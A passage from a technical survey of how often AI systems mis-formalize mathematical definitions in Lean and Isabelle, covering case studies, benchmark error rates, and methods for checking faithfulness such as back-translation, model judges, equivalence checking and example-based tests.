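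Agents wrote two definitions of it for different parts of the book, and both were wrong. One ignored the vertical pairs. The other accounted for them but changed the rightmost copies of k + 1 in each row instead of the leftmost. Agents proved the lemmas that were provable with the broken definition and left comments and counterexamples for those that were false, but they did not work out how to repair the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have made this worse by emphasizing progress on proofs, while reviewing agents resisted changes to existing code.

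Correcting such problems in LCS-Bench took a lot of human work. The experts, who all co-wrote the paper and had graduate training in logic and programming languages, spent about six person-months on the project. They gave feedback on more than 600 tracked issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Because this 30% includes theorems, and experts also stepped in to resolve real ambiguities, it is not an error rate for definitions.

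Feng and colleagues also counted a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, and removed unfaithful statements even if they had been proved. If a reviewer found that an approved definition was wrong, the project reverted everything that relied on it. This removes the incentive to patch, because a proof that depends on a wrong definition does not count as progress. By contrast, Gloeckle and colleagues checked only a selection of key statements and definitions by hand, and acknowledge that others may be unfaithful.

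### Faithful definitions that are hard to reuse

A definition can be faithful and still be a poor basis for further work. Suppose an agent needs prime numbers in the third step of a proof and writes:

```lean
def StepThreePrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  Nat.Prime p
```

`StepThreePrime` means exactly "prime", but Mathlib states its theorems about primes in terms of `Nat.Prime`, and Lean's simplifier will not normally apply them to `StepThreePrime` until someone unfolds the definition. The name also wrongly suggests a connection with the number 3. The definition is faithful but has poor reusability, meaning that later work needs workarounds to use it. The earlier toy definition `IsPrime` is convenient for theorems about remainders but unfaithful.

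Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied reusability in a formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. The theorem states that, for a broad class of spaces, every cohomology group whose index is greater than the space's dimension is zero. Cohomology groups are a sequence of algebraic objects that record obstacles to combining local data on a space into global data. The researchers wrote the theorem statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, and gave the AI system Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. The agent completed the formal proof in nine active days and added 62 definitions of its own.

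One of the two authors, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, reviewed the code and found that only one of the 62 definitions was done correctly, the one describing the inclusion of a closed subset in a space. Mathlib already had the corresponding definition for open subsets, which the agent probably copied.

The complaints about the other 61 definitions were about generality and design, not falsehood. For example, the agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on topological spaces, which was all the proof needed. A library designer would have defined them more generally, so that they also worked for sheaves of rings. Another definition gave a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of a space, which is simpler to write with `<`. A third, `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, was equivalent to Mathlib's existing `sheafSections`, and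 most of the words in its name were unrelated to what it defined.

These faults do not cast doubt on the theorem, because its statement mentions none of the 62 definitions and Lean checked the proof. But in LCS-Bench, the agents' definitions appear in the theorem statements, so a mistake in one changes what the theorems mean.

The figure of 1 in 62 is also one person's judgment of one project, by the standards of a library that people maintain by hand. Ilin and Nugent accept that such code could still be useful in a large repository of generated results, where an AI agent can search many narrow definitions for the one it needs.

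Duplicate definitions are another obstacle to reuse. In the combinatorics textbook, agents defined N-partitions, a standard notion in the subject, separately in three chapters. The three versions were equivalent and therefore equally faithful, but a theorem about one did not apply directly to the others. When agents created a shared version to replace them, they switched only two of the chapters to it. The third had 8,000 lines of code built on its own version, so the agents kept that version and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

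Some evaluations distinguish faithfulness from reusability. Meek and colleagues score semantic correctness separately from the reuse of Mathlib and of results elsewhere in the project. Rammal and colleagues give separate scores for faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality, but a statement passes only if all three are high enough, so a faithful but badly written one can fail.

Later papers blur this distinction further. *Sage* (2026) uses a single "semantic rater" both to look for missing hypotheses and to penalize code that is not general enough or that reinvents parts of Mathlib. Feng and colleagues cite Ilin and Nugent together with Meek and colleagues as showing that Lean's acceptance overstates "formalization quality". Both studies show this, but in different senses of the phrase. Meek and colleagues found statements whose meaning differs from the textbook's, whereas the result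 of 1 in 62 does not imply that the other 61 definitions were unfaithful.

### Why review fixed theorem statements but not definitions

After the first review, Ilin and Nugent turned the complaints into a checklist and had agents revise the code for about two weeks. The same expert then reviewed it again. The agents had made every change to theorem statements that the first review specifically requested, but the definitions had not noticeably improved.

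Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to whether an agent could tell when it had finished. For instance, several theorems assumed a short exact sequence (a standard way of relating three algebraic objects) "coming from an injective presentation", although they were true for any short exact sequence. To fix such a theorem, an agent deletes the extra condition and repairs the proof until Lean accepts it.

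No such test shows whether one definition is better than another. A definition's value depends on whether people can use it in later work, most of which does not exist yet. Nothing in the project needed subsheaves of rings, so the narrow definition of finitely generated subsheaves passed every check the agent could run.

When the reviewer named a theorem to generalize, the agents did it, but when asked to find similar cases themselves, they found almost none of value. The reviewer also asked for a set of general lemmas about cohomology, so that later proofs would not have to unfold its definition. Instead, the agents added a narrow lemma whenever a proof needed one, producing a file of almost 800 lines. They did much better with the same request for the dimension of a space, which has a simpler definition. Ilin and Nugent take this as a sign that agents can design well if the instructions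 are specific enough.

If this explanation is right, agents should find it easier to repair an unfaithful definition than a poorly designed one, once someone has located the error. "Add the eigenvariable condition" is as specific as "delete this assumption", and the textbook shows what the result should be.

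## How often machine-written definitions are wrong

The errors described so far come from projects where someone went looking for them, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. In studies that count failures, the rates for definitions range from about 3% to more than 80%, mostly because the studies count different things.

### Competition problems

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, made an early and influential count. They asked Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, to translate school competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. They then checked 150 randomly chosen translations by hand, 50 each from algebra, number theory and intermediate algebra. Codex had translated 38 of them perfectly. For the other 112, the researchers recorded what went wrong, often listing several faults for one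 problem:

| Fault | Problems |
|---|---|
| Failure to align definitions or concepts | 46 |
| Wrong application of functions | 35 |
| Incomplete, ill-formed or unclear prompt | 26 |
| Inconsistent or missing assumption | 26 |
| Syntax or type error | 20 |
| Definition missing from Isabelle | 15 |
| Other | 9 |

Misaligned definitions are the most common fault in Wu and colleagues' table, affecting 46 of the 112 failed problems (41%) and making up 26% of the 177 faults listed. Wu and colleagues attribute the majority of failures to misaligned definitions, but the table shows a majority only in number theory, where they affected 18 of 33 failed problems. Adding the 15 problems for which Isabelle lacked a definition would bring the total to at most 61 of 112 (54%), since some problems may have had both faults.

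"Misaligned" also has a narrow meaning here. Codex often failed to connect the phrase "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for it, or to write a factorial as `fact n`. In a problem about a linear function, it wrote `linear f` as if Isabelle already had a suitable notion with that name. Codex formalized this problem correctly when the researchers added a related problem about a line to the prompt. In these examples, Codex failed to find or use the right library item, but it did not write a faulty definition of its own. Wu and colleagues chose competition problems partly because Isabelle's libraries already contain most of the notions that such problems involve.

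Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, report a very different breakdown of errors for similar material. They used language models to translate competition and undergraduate problems into Lean, filtered the results automatically, and had 12 experts at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists review what was left. The experts kept 72% of the statements they reviewed. Of the errors the researchers classified, 83.3% concerned conditions and only 3.3% concerned definitions. They do not report how many errors they classified.

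One of the condition errors is in a problem about 30 students, each of whom has at most 5 friends. The Lean version leaves out the limit of 5. Mathlib already has everything else the problem needs, such as finite sets and greatest elements, so the model had to define almost nothing and only list the conditions. Most competition problems also need almost no new definitions, which is the main reason definition errors are so rare in this count.

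The category is also an odd one. For Yu and colleagues, a definition error is a variable of the wrong type, or an object with no mathematical meaning or no connection to the subject of the problem. One of their examples is a problem that calls a positive integer n "good" if φ(n) + 4τ(n) = n. Here φ(n) is the number of positive integers up to n that share no factor with n except 1, and τ(n) is the number of divisors of n. The model wrote:

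```lean
def isGood (n : ℕ) := n.totient + 4 * n.divisors.card = n
```

Yu and colleagues object that φ(0) is undefined. In Mathlib, however, φ(0) has the default value 0, and the theorem that uses `isGood` considers only positive n, for which the definition matches the problem exactly. They also classify a geometry statement as a definition error because it leaves out the order of four points on a circle, though most people would call that a missing condition.

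Whether a missing condition counts as a definition error depends on where it belongs. A model that drops "at most 5 friends" from a theorem makes a condition error. The agent that dropped the eigenvariable condition from the rule for "for all" made the same kind of mistake, but it produced a wrong definition. The 3.3% figure is therefore poor evidence that models write definitions well. If anything, the 83.3% figure is a reason for concern, because definitions in advanced mathematics often consist of long lists of conditions.

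### Definitions from encyclopedias and textbooks

In *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025) asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to translate definitions from Wikipedia's machine learning pages and from research papers into Isabelle. On the first attempt, Isabelle accepted GPT-4o's translations of 5 of the 46 Wikipedia definitions and 4 of the 30 from papers. It accepted 62 of GPT-4o's translations of 244 competition problems, about twice the rate for definitions.

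Some of the failures were trivial, such as GPT-4o using the real numbers without importing the library file that defines them. When the researchers corrected the imports, Isabelle accepted 16 of the 46 Wikipedia definitions, 7 of the 30 from papers and 164 of the 244 competition problems, so the definitions were still harder than the problems. Giving GPT-4o the library's own code for the relevant notions did not help. With the imports still corrected, the number of accepted Wikipedia definitions fell from 16 to 9.

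These numbers measure how often Isabelle accepts a definition, and the share of definitions that are faithful can only be lower. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that item i beats item j as p_i / (p_i + p_j), where p_i and p_j are positive scores. GPT-4o's definition contains the right formula, and Isabelle accepts it once the import is right. But the definition applies the formula to any two real numbers, so scores of 2 and −1 give a probability of 2.

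*MathAtlas* is a far larger test and also estimates faithfulness. The benchmark contains about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks, including roughly 10,000 definitions. The best result on definitions came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, with worked examples in its prompt. Lean accepted 28.5% of its definitions. A second model, CriticLean, compared the accepted ones with the textbook and judged 58.5% of them faithful, so 16.7% of all the definitions passed both checks.

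Out of 1,000 definitions, Lean would reject 715. These are a nuisance to whoever is building the library, but they mislead no one, because Lean reports the error. Of the 285 definitions that Lean would accept, 167 would also pass the comparison with the textbook. The other 118, or 41% of those accepted, would fail it, and these are the misformalized definitions.

That share depends on the grader, CriticLean, which agreed with human labels on 80% of a small test set of definitions. If it was wrong equally often here, the true share of accepted definitions that are faithful could be anywhere from 38.5% to 78.5%, depending on whether it was mostly too lenient or too strict. The overall rate of correct definitions would then be between 11% and 22%.

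The same model formalized 7.8% of theorem statements correctly, a lower rate than for definitions, and the best of the models trained specifically for formalization reached 9.8%. This is evidence against the idea that definitions are the hardest thing to formalize, but some of the theorem statements may have failed because of faulty definitions. Stating a theorem about a notion that Mathlib lacks requires defining the notion first, and the prompt instructed the model to supply such background itself.

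The model correctly formalized 27.9% of the definitions that have a match in Mathlib and 16.8% of the rest. These two rates cannot average to 16.7%, but they fit the overall figure of 20.3% in the paper's introduction, so they probably come from a different run. The gap could arise because a definition is easier to write when its building blocks are in the library, or because the model had seen Mathlib's version in training.

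The test was in some ways harder than a real project. The model could not run Lean and fix its mistakes, and it was normally given only the definition itself. Textbook definitions often rely on notation or assumptions from earlier pages, but adding the passage just before the definition lowered the score slightly, from 16.7% to 15.2%.

### Stronger models with access to Lean

Feng and colleagues tested 17 models on LCS-Bench, including some much stronger than gpt-oss-120b. Each of the 327 tasks gives the model one item from the logic textbook, correct Lean code for everything the item relies on, and a template with the names to use. A program checks whether the model's code is equivalent to the reference version. The best score was 20.3%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 both reached as agents that could run Lean and revise their code. The items include definitions, theorems and examples,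 and definitions were among the easier kinds.

Access to Lean changed how the models failed more than how often they failed. Without extended reasoning or access to Lean, Claude Opus 4.6 produced code that compiled for 70.5% of the items and passed the checker for 16.8%. As an agent, it produced code that compiled for 99.4% and passed for 20.1%. The share of items with code that Lean accepted but the checker did not rose from 54% to 79%. In *MathAtlas*, most failures are exposed when Lean rejects the code. An agent that keeps editing until its file compiles removes that signal, so its wrong or doubtful code looks finished.

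The 79% may include faithful definitions, so it is not an exact measure of the share of unfaithful code. The checker compares definitions by unfolding them completely and then trying some simple automated reasoning. It can establish that `2 * n` and `n + n` are the same, but it can reject a faithful definition if showing its equivalence to the reference takes a more substantial proof. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their scores as conservative.

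An item also passes only if every part of it does. The average item has 6.5 declarations and the longest has 57, so a single mismatch can fail a submission that is mostly right. When Feng and colleagues compared 19,072 theorem declarations one at a time, their checker passed 62%. The same work can therefore look about 20% or 60% right, depending on whether one counts whole items or single declarations.

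A stronger model than gpt-oss-120b might have done only moderately better on the graduate textbook definitions. On LCS-Bench, with extended reasoning but no access to Lean, gpt-oss-120b scored 15.5% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19.7%. This is weak evidence, because LCS-Bench is a different benchmark with a different grader.

### Definitions that rest on many others

Performance falls as items depend on longer chains of earlier notions. *MathAtlas* records the length of the longest such chain beneath each item, with a median of 17 and a maximum of 80. The average is about 6 in set theory and logic and about 50 in books on Lie algebras (algebraic structures used to study continuous symmetry). On the roughly 700 items with the longest chains, gpt-oss-120b got 2.6% right. Only about 100 of these items are definitions, so the error rate for definitions alone may be different.

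The length of the chain may not be the only cause. The deepest items come mainly from algebraic geometry and Lie theory. Mathlib is less likely to contain the background they need, because volunteers have built it from the bottom up. A model that fails on one of these items may have trouble with the subject, the missing background or the number of notions involved.

In LCS-Bench, scores are highest in the chapters that introduce propositional and first-order logic and drop to almost zero in two later chapters on more advanced theorems about proofs. Mistakes from earlier chapters cannot explain the drop, because every task comes with correct code for the earlier items. In a real project, such mistakes would cause additional errors. Even with correct earlier code, no model scored above 6.9% when it had to write a whole subsection, which contains about three items on average.

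Feng and colleagues also examined which features made an item hard for Claude Opus 4.6. Short items passed 12.5 percentage points more often than the others. Items that refer to a figure passed 16.1 points less often, and items about bound variables and substitution 12.9 points less often. The vocabulary of substitution, among the textbook's most error-prone, includes the free-for condition in the rule for "for all", which is behind the project's best-documented mistake.

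### Results with frontier models

The newest studies use more recent models but do not measure how often definitions are unfaithful. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, each with an informal proof to translate into Lean. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas missing from the library, which supports the view that definitions are a bottleneck. But mathematicians wrote and audited the target statements, so a bad auxiliary definition could prevent a proof without changing what the theorem means.

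Writing definitions that later work must build on is a harder test. Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026), in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, found that no model passed it more than half the time when given raw textbook wording. The failures include definitions that are faithful but too narrow to reuse, so the failure rate does not measure how often definitions are unfaithful.

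### Whether definitions are the main failure

The studies that report a rate or a breakdown of errors differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Model | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Codex | The researchers | 46 of 112 failed problems had a misaligned definition or concept |
| Yu and colleagues | Several language models | Human experts, after automatic filters | 3.3% of classified errors concerned definitions |
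| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Isabelle | 9 of 76 definitions accepted on the first attempt |
| *MathAtlas* | gpt-oss-120b | Lean, then CriticLean | 16.7% of about 10,000 definitions correct |
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 | Comparison with a reference | 20.3% of 327 items of all kinds passed |

There is little evidence that definitions account for the largest share of errors. Their share depends on how many new definitions a task requires, and competition problems require very few. There is also no good evidence that definitions are harder to translate than theorems from the same book, and both textbook benchmarks suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues found definitions harder, but they compared them with competition problems.

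Users of an AI-written library would most want to know how often experts find a definition unfaithful when a current frontier model, working as an agent, has got Lean to accept it. That figure is missing. The closest is the 41% from graduate textbooks, but it describes an older model that could not run Lean, and a fallible model did the grading. The error count for Claude's CLEVER specifications is low, but it is mostly self-assessed and covers only simple programs.

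Even a low error rate could do a lot of damage, because definitions build on one another. In LCS-Bench, an early lemma about the soundness of a proof system depends on 79 other declarations. If each had an independent 1% chance of being unfaithful, the chance that all 79 were faithful would be 0.99⁷⁹, or about 45%. Real errors are not independent, and not every one would change what the lemma means. But counting wrong items gives an error in an example that nothing else uses the same weight as an error in a definition that the rest of the book depends on.

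## Comparing a formal definition with its source text

Estimating how often machine-written definitions are wrong requires comparing the Lean code with the text it translates. Mathematicians can do this for a few dozen definitions, but hardly for the 10,000 in *MathAtlas*. Researchers have automated the comparison in four ways: translating the code back into English, asking a model to judge the code, proving it equivalent to a trusted reference, and matching it phrase by phrase with the source.

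### Translating back into English

In back-translation, a model writes out in English what the Lean code means, without seeing the source, and then a person or another model compares the two English texts. For the toy definition `IsPrime`, an accurate back-translation is "p is a prime number greater than 3". Anyone who wanted a definition of "prime" would notice the mistake, even without knowing Lean.

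The method fails when the English is less exact than the code. For example, a draw might be defined as m − n = 0, where the scores m and n are natural numbers. "The difference between the scores is 0" is a natural translation, but it hides that Lean evaluates 3 − 5 to 0, so the definition counts a 3–5 result as a draw. A model may also translate a definition's name instead of its body and write "p is prime" because the definition is called `IsPrime`. In both cases the English matches the source, so a reader comparing the two would not see the error.

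Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tested back-translation on theorem statements that they had altered by fixed rules, such as dropping a condition or swapping "for all" and "there exists". They illustrate the problem with a theorem about a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K (for sets of real numbers, one that is closed and bounded). The theorem states that f attains its maximum:

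There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Swapping the quantifiers gives "for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

Mohammad and Sheikh set back-translation to wrongly flag 3% of the faithful statements, and it caught 58.9% of the altered ones. A model that judged the code directly caught 63.3%. Both did worst on type changes, catching about 40%, probably because English sentences often leave types unstated. A method that tests what a statement implies caught 89.6%.

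These figures are weak evidence. The benchmark supposedly contains 2,183 items, but the published breakdown adds up to 2,132. The paper also says a theorem about groups has the same testable consequences when formalized for monoids, which need not have inverses, but the theorem is false for monoids.

### Asking a model to judge

A model judge receives the source text and the Lean code, usually with a scoring guide, and returns a verdict or a grade. It needs no reference and can assess a definition written in any style.

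*MathAtlas* includes MA-Align, a test of such judges. The test consists of 200 definitions and statements from graduate textbooks, each with a formalization that Lean accepts and a label of "aligned" or "misaligned". The best judge, GPT-5.2, gave the correct label for 86% of the definitions and 80% of the statements. CriticLean, the model that graded the main benchmark, reached 80% and 75%.

GPT-5.2's lead may come partly from its prompt, which contained examples from the same collection of textbooks. On two older tests with easier mathematics, GPT-5.2 scored below CriticLean (82.1% against 82.6%, and 79.0% against 86.4%).

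*Beyond Compilation* accepts a translated theorem statement only if it compiles and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both give it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%). The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections. Six of the rejected translations had failed to compile. The judges rejected the other seven, and the reviewers confirmed only four of those rejections.

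Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too, since any two of them agreed on between 76% and 91% of the cases in this sample. They disagreed widely about one translation from another part of the study. The source states that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix is therefore closed under products and inverses but does not contain the identity, so the translated statement is false. Gemini gave this translation 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

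How much a rejection means also depends on how often the translations are wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones:

- If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct.
- If only 10 of 1,000 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct.

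The results in *Beyond Compilation* fit this pattern. Of 227 translations by an agent based on GPT-5.2, 198 compiled. The two judges rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers agreed with 54 of the rejections (81%). GPT-5.2 was the only judge of translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it rejected 54 that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors (7%). They attributed 32 to errors by the judge, 11 to flaws in the source statements and 7 to one or the other. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave grades of 10 and 2 to essentially identical translations.

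The reviewing models make mistakes too. When tested on translations that people had labeled, the same procedure missed about one error in six. One reviewer was also assessing its own translations. But some of the evidence against GPT-5.2 does not depend on any reviewer, because GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent. No one reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the overall error rate of the newer models is unknown.

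False rejections can also introduce errors. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) analyzes systems in which a model keeps revising a formalization until it passes every check or runs out of attempts. A correct first draft can end up wrong only if some check rejects it, because otherwise the system returns it unchanged. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects a correct definition of "prime", the model might respond by adding a condition that makes the definition wrong, and the next round of checks might miss the error.

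### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a trusted formal definition already exists, a program can try to prove that the new one is equivalent to it. A proof shows that the new definition is right if the trusted one is. The two may still be equivalent if the attempt fails, because the program may not have found the proof.

The equivalence checker that Feng and colleagues built for LCS-Bench needs both of its steps, unfolding and automated reasoning, even to match `n + n` with `2 * n`. Unfolding would turn both expressions into 10 if n were 5, but it can't turn one into the other when n is unspecified. In the second step, a Lean tool called `grind` proves that they are equal.

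For an inductive type, the checker requires the same constructors, in any order, and compares each one only by unfolding. For example, the textbook's rule for proving "for all" statements is a constructor with two side conditions. If a model stated both conditions correctly but joined them in the opposite order, the checker would reject the rule, because unfolding does not turn "P and Q" into "Q and P".

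Feng and colleagues compared the LCS-Bench checker with another checker, BEq+, on 19,072 theorem declarations. The two agreed on 90.9% of them. BEq+ accepted 708 of the 7,267 declarations that the LCS-Bench checker rejected, and did not accept 1,036 that the LCS-Bench checker accepted. Counting an item as correct if either checker accepted it raised the average benchmark score by only 0.4 percentage points. This suggests that missed equivalences between theorems are not the main reason for the low scores, although both checkers could be missing the same ones. BEq+ does not handle definitions, so there is no similar comparison for them.

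Proving an equivalence can require real mathematics. Consider these two definitions of a set of numbers:

- the whole numbers greater than 2;
- the whole numbers n greater than 2 for which no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.

Two definitions can define the same set even when proving it requires proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Most cases are far easier, but automated search still misses many of them. *Beyond Compilation* ran an equivalence search on 183 pairs of translations of the same statement. Two judges had accepted both translations in every pair, and a human expert had confirmed one translation in each pair, so most pairs were probably equivalent. The search found a proof for 113 pairs and left 70 unresolved. It succeeded on all 46 pairs that differed only superficially, but on only 67 of the other 137.

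New definitions seldom have a reference, because an author could normally just use a trusted version if the library had one. Xu and colleagues point out that writing a reference may require solving the task, and that one text has many valid formalizations. For example, one author might define a network as a set of links, and another as a relation that holds between connected points. Before a program can compare these definitions, someone has to specify how to convert one kind of object into the other. LCS-Bench avoids this problem by giving the model a template that fixes the names and constructors. A program generates the template from the reference library, so the library has to exist first.

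The reference can also be wrong, as about half of the specifications in CLEVER were. A new definition proved equivalent to a wrong reference contains the same mistake.

### Matching phrase with phrase

ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, contains one such faulty reference. The source is a theorem about a vector space V in Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. Earlier in the book, Axler explains that F stands for either the real numbers ℝ or the complex numbers ℂ, and the theorem covers spaces of both kinds. ProofNet's Lean version covers only complex spaces:

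```lean
[InnerProductSpace ℂ V]
```

The experts who later corrected the benchmark replaced ℂ with a variable that can stand for either ℝ or ℂ. The original version is a true theorem, but it could not be used for a later result about real spaces. The error is easy to overlook because neither ℝ nor ℂ appears in the theorem's own wording.

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, use this example to introduce FaithAlign, a benchmark for finding the exact place where a formalization goes wrong. (Feng also led the work on LCS-Bench.) For each item, a model receives:

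- the source statement;
- passages from elsewhere in the book that the statement relies on;
- any assumptions that the experts had to add because the book leaves a choice open;
- the Lean code;
- the Lean definitions that the code uses.

The model returns a list of links, each of which connects a phrase in the source to a piece of code and is labeled "faithful" or "unfaithful". If a condition appears only in the source or only in the Lean code, the model links it to nothing. One unfaithful link makes the whole item unfaithful. In the example from Axler, the link from the explanation of F to `InnerProductSpace ℂ V` is unfaithful and the others are faithful, so a reader can see that only the scalar field needs fixing.

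Four experts with graduate training spent about eight person-months preparing the benchmark. Its 460 items include both definitions and theorems, and come from LCS-Bench, MA-Align, the corrected version of ProofNet and formalizations of Euclid's *Elements*. The items contain 4,982 links, of which 750 are unfaithful. The unfaithful links occur in 296 items, and the other 164 items are faithful.

The main score is defect F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the defects reported by a model that are real, and recall is the share of the real defects that the model reports. Then

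F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose there are 10 defects and a model flags 8, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 6/8 = 75%, its recall is 6/10 = 60%, and its F1 is 67%. A model that flagged everything as a defect would have high recall but low precision, so its F1 would be low.

FaithAlign also gives partial credit based on how closely the model's selection matches the experts'. If the experts marked 20 characters and the model marked those 20 plus 20 more, the overlap is 2 × 20 / (20 + 40) = 67%. A link's credit is the geometric mean of the overlaps at its two ends.

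GPT-6 Astra had the highest defect F1 of the eight models tested, at 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items. On the 163 items with two or more defects, it found them all in only 4.5%, or about seven items. It therefore found the defect in about 71% of the items that had just one. When an item had exactly two defects, it found one and missed the other in 68% of cases, more often than would be expected if it found each defect independently.

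Strict scoring explains only a little of this. When Feng and colleagues allowed one reported link to cover several of the experts' links, the share of items with every defect found rose from 34.3% to 39.2%, and from 4.5% to 9.8% for items with two or more defects. Astra also had no feedback from Lean on whether its mathematics was correct, so an agent with a proof assistant might do better.

Astra was much better at judging whole items. Its average accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items was 93.1%. That may be enough for deciding whether to admit a definition to a library, since a single defect is a reason to reject it. Repairing a definition requires finding every defect, and a model that corrects the one it has found will often leave another, so whoever repairs the definition needs to rerun the check after each correction.

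Many of the missed defects depend on text outside the statement. Astra failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involve supporting passages or Lean definitions to anything, even though it had the relevant material. The agents that built the LCS-Bench library also often missed assumptions that the textbook had introduced pages earlier.

### When the source allows several readings

Sometimes the available text does not determine whether a formalization is faithful. FaithAlign's companion set, FaithAlign-Gap, therefore allows a third label, "undecidable", for a link whose reasonable readings give different answers. An item is undecidable if it has at least one such link and no definite defect, because a definite defect makes the item unfaithful under any reading of the rest.

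One example is Euclid's theorem that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version assumes a triangle with two equal sides and does not exclude a third equal side, so it also covers equilateral triangles. Whether this is faithful depends on what "isosceles" means. Feng and colleagues gave Astra the same theorem and the same code with different information about the word, and ran each version three times:

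| Information about "isosceles" | Correct verdict | Astra's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| At least two sides are equal | Faithful | Faithful in all three runs |
| Exactly two sides are equal | Unfaithful | Unfaithful in all three runs |
| None | Undecidable | Faithful in all three runs |

Astra applied either meaning correctly when given one, but otherwise defaulted to the first. It did better on a matrix theorem that does not specify what kind of numbers the entries are. The Lean version uses real numbers, and Astra labeled it undecidable every time.

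FaithAlign-Gap has 146 items, each without the supporting passages and added assumptions. The experts judged 85 of them undecidable. Astra recognized 28.2% of these as undecidable, the best result of the eight models, while Claude Opus 5 recognized 2.4%. The mathematics was not the obstacle, since Astra correctly judged 96.9% of the faithful versions and all of the unfaithful ones when Feng and colleagues supplied one reading or the other for the same 85 items. For 52 of the 85, Astra judged both readings correctly every time but never recognized that the item was undecidable without a supplied reading.

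This happens less often in practice than in the test, because the researchers removed information that a reviewer with the book could look up. They also wrote some of the alternative readings themselves, and a few are far-fetched. In one, a logic may have uncountably many predicate symbols, although the textbook says there are countably many.

Looking up a term does not always help. Euclid's definition of "isosceles" excludes equilateral triangles, while many modern authors include them. The theorem is true under both definitions, and a formalizer could use either. FaithAlign's experts had to write down the more general meaning as an added assumption before they could label the Lean code faithful.

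In such cases, even a perfect judge can't determine whether a definition is faithful by comparing the code with the source. Someone has to choose a reading of the source and record it. A judge can then check whether the definition matches that reading, but not whether the reading was the right choice.

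## Testing a definition by what can be proved about it

A proof assistant can prove what follows from a definition, and people can often compare those results with what they know should follow. It cannot prove that the definition is faithful to the intended notion.

### Examples, non-examples and expected properties

The simplest tests are particular cases. Here are three for the toy definition `IsPrime`, "prime and greater than 3":

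```lean
example : IsPrime 5 := by norm_num [IsPrime]
example : ¬ IsPrime 4 := by norm_num [IsPrime]
example : IsPrime 2 := by norm_num [IsPrime]
```

The keyword `example` states a theorem without naming it, `¬` means "not", and `norm_num` is a Mathlib tool that proves facts about specific numbers. Lean accepts the first two lines and rejects the last, because 3 < 2 is false. An author who expects 2 to be prime now knows that something is wrong.

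The expected answer has to come from someone who understands the concept. An AI agent that thought 2 was not prime might write `¬ IsPrime 2` as its test, and Lean would accept it.

A general property covers infinitely many cases at once. For example, every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. This is false of `IsPrime`, since no `IsPrime` number divides 4, so trying to prove it would expose the error. Other textbook facts about primes remain true of `IsPrime`. There are infinitely many `IsPrime` numbers, and an `IsPrime` number that divides a product always divides one of the factors. An author could prove both theorems without noticing the error. Similarly, the missing conditions in LCS-Bench's rule for "for all" were discovered only when an agent reached a theorem that depended on them.

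Contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, a Lean collection of open problems and related statements, are asked to supply such tests with every new definition. The collection's entry in Reservoir, Lean's package registry, distinguishes two kinds. A "test statement" works like a programmer's unit test, a short check that one piece of code behaves as expected. An "API statement" develops basic theory around the new definition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, counts 2,144 test statements and 608 API statements, together 36.4% of the total. These counts show how much work contributors put into testing, but not how many errors they found.

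### Searching for unintended instances

Tests of this kind rely on someone thinking of the right case, but an automated prover can search for errors more widely. Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the same collection. According to *Formal Conjectures*, people who inspect its results mainly find misformalizations. If a famous open problem turns out to have a three-line proof, the most likely explanation is that the Lean version is an easier problem. A person still has to read the proof, because AI systems also prove new results.

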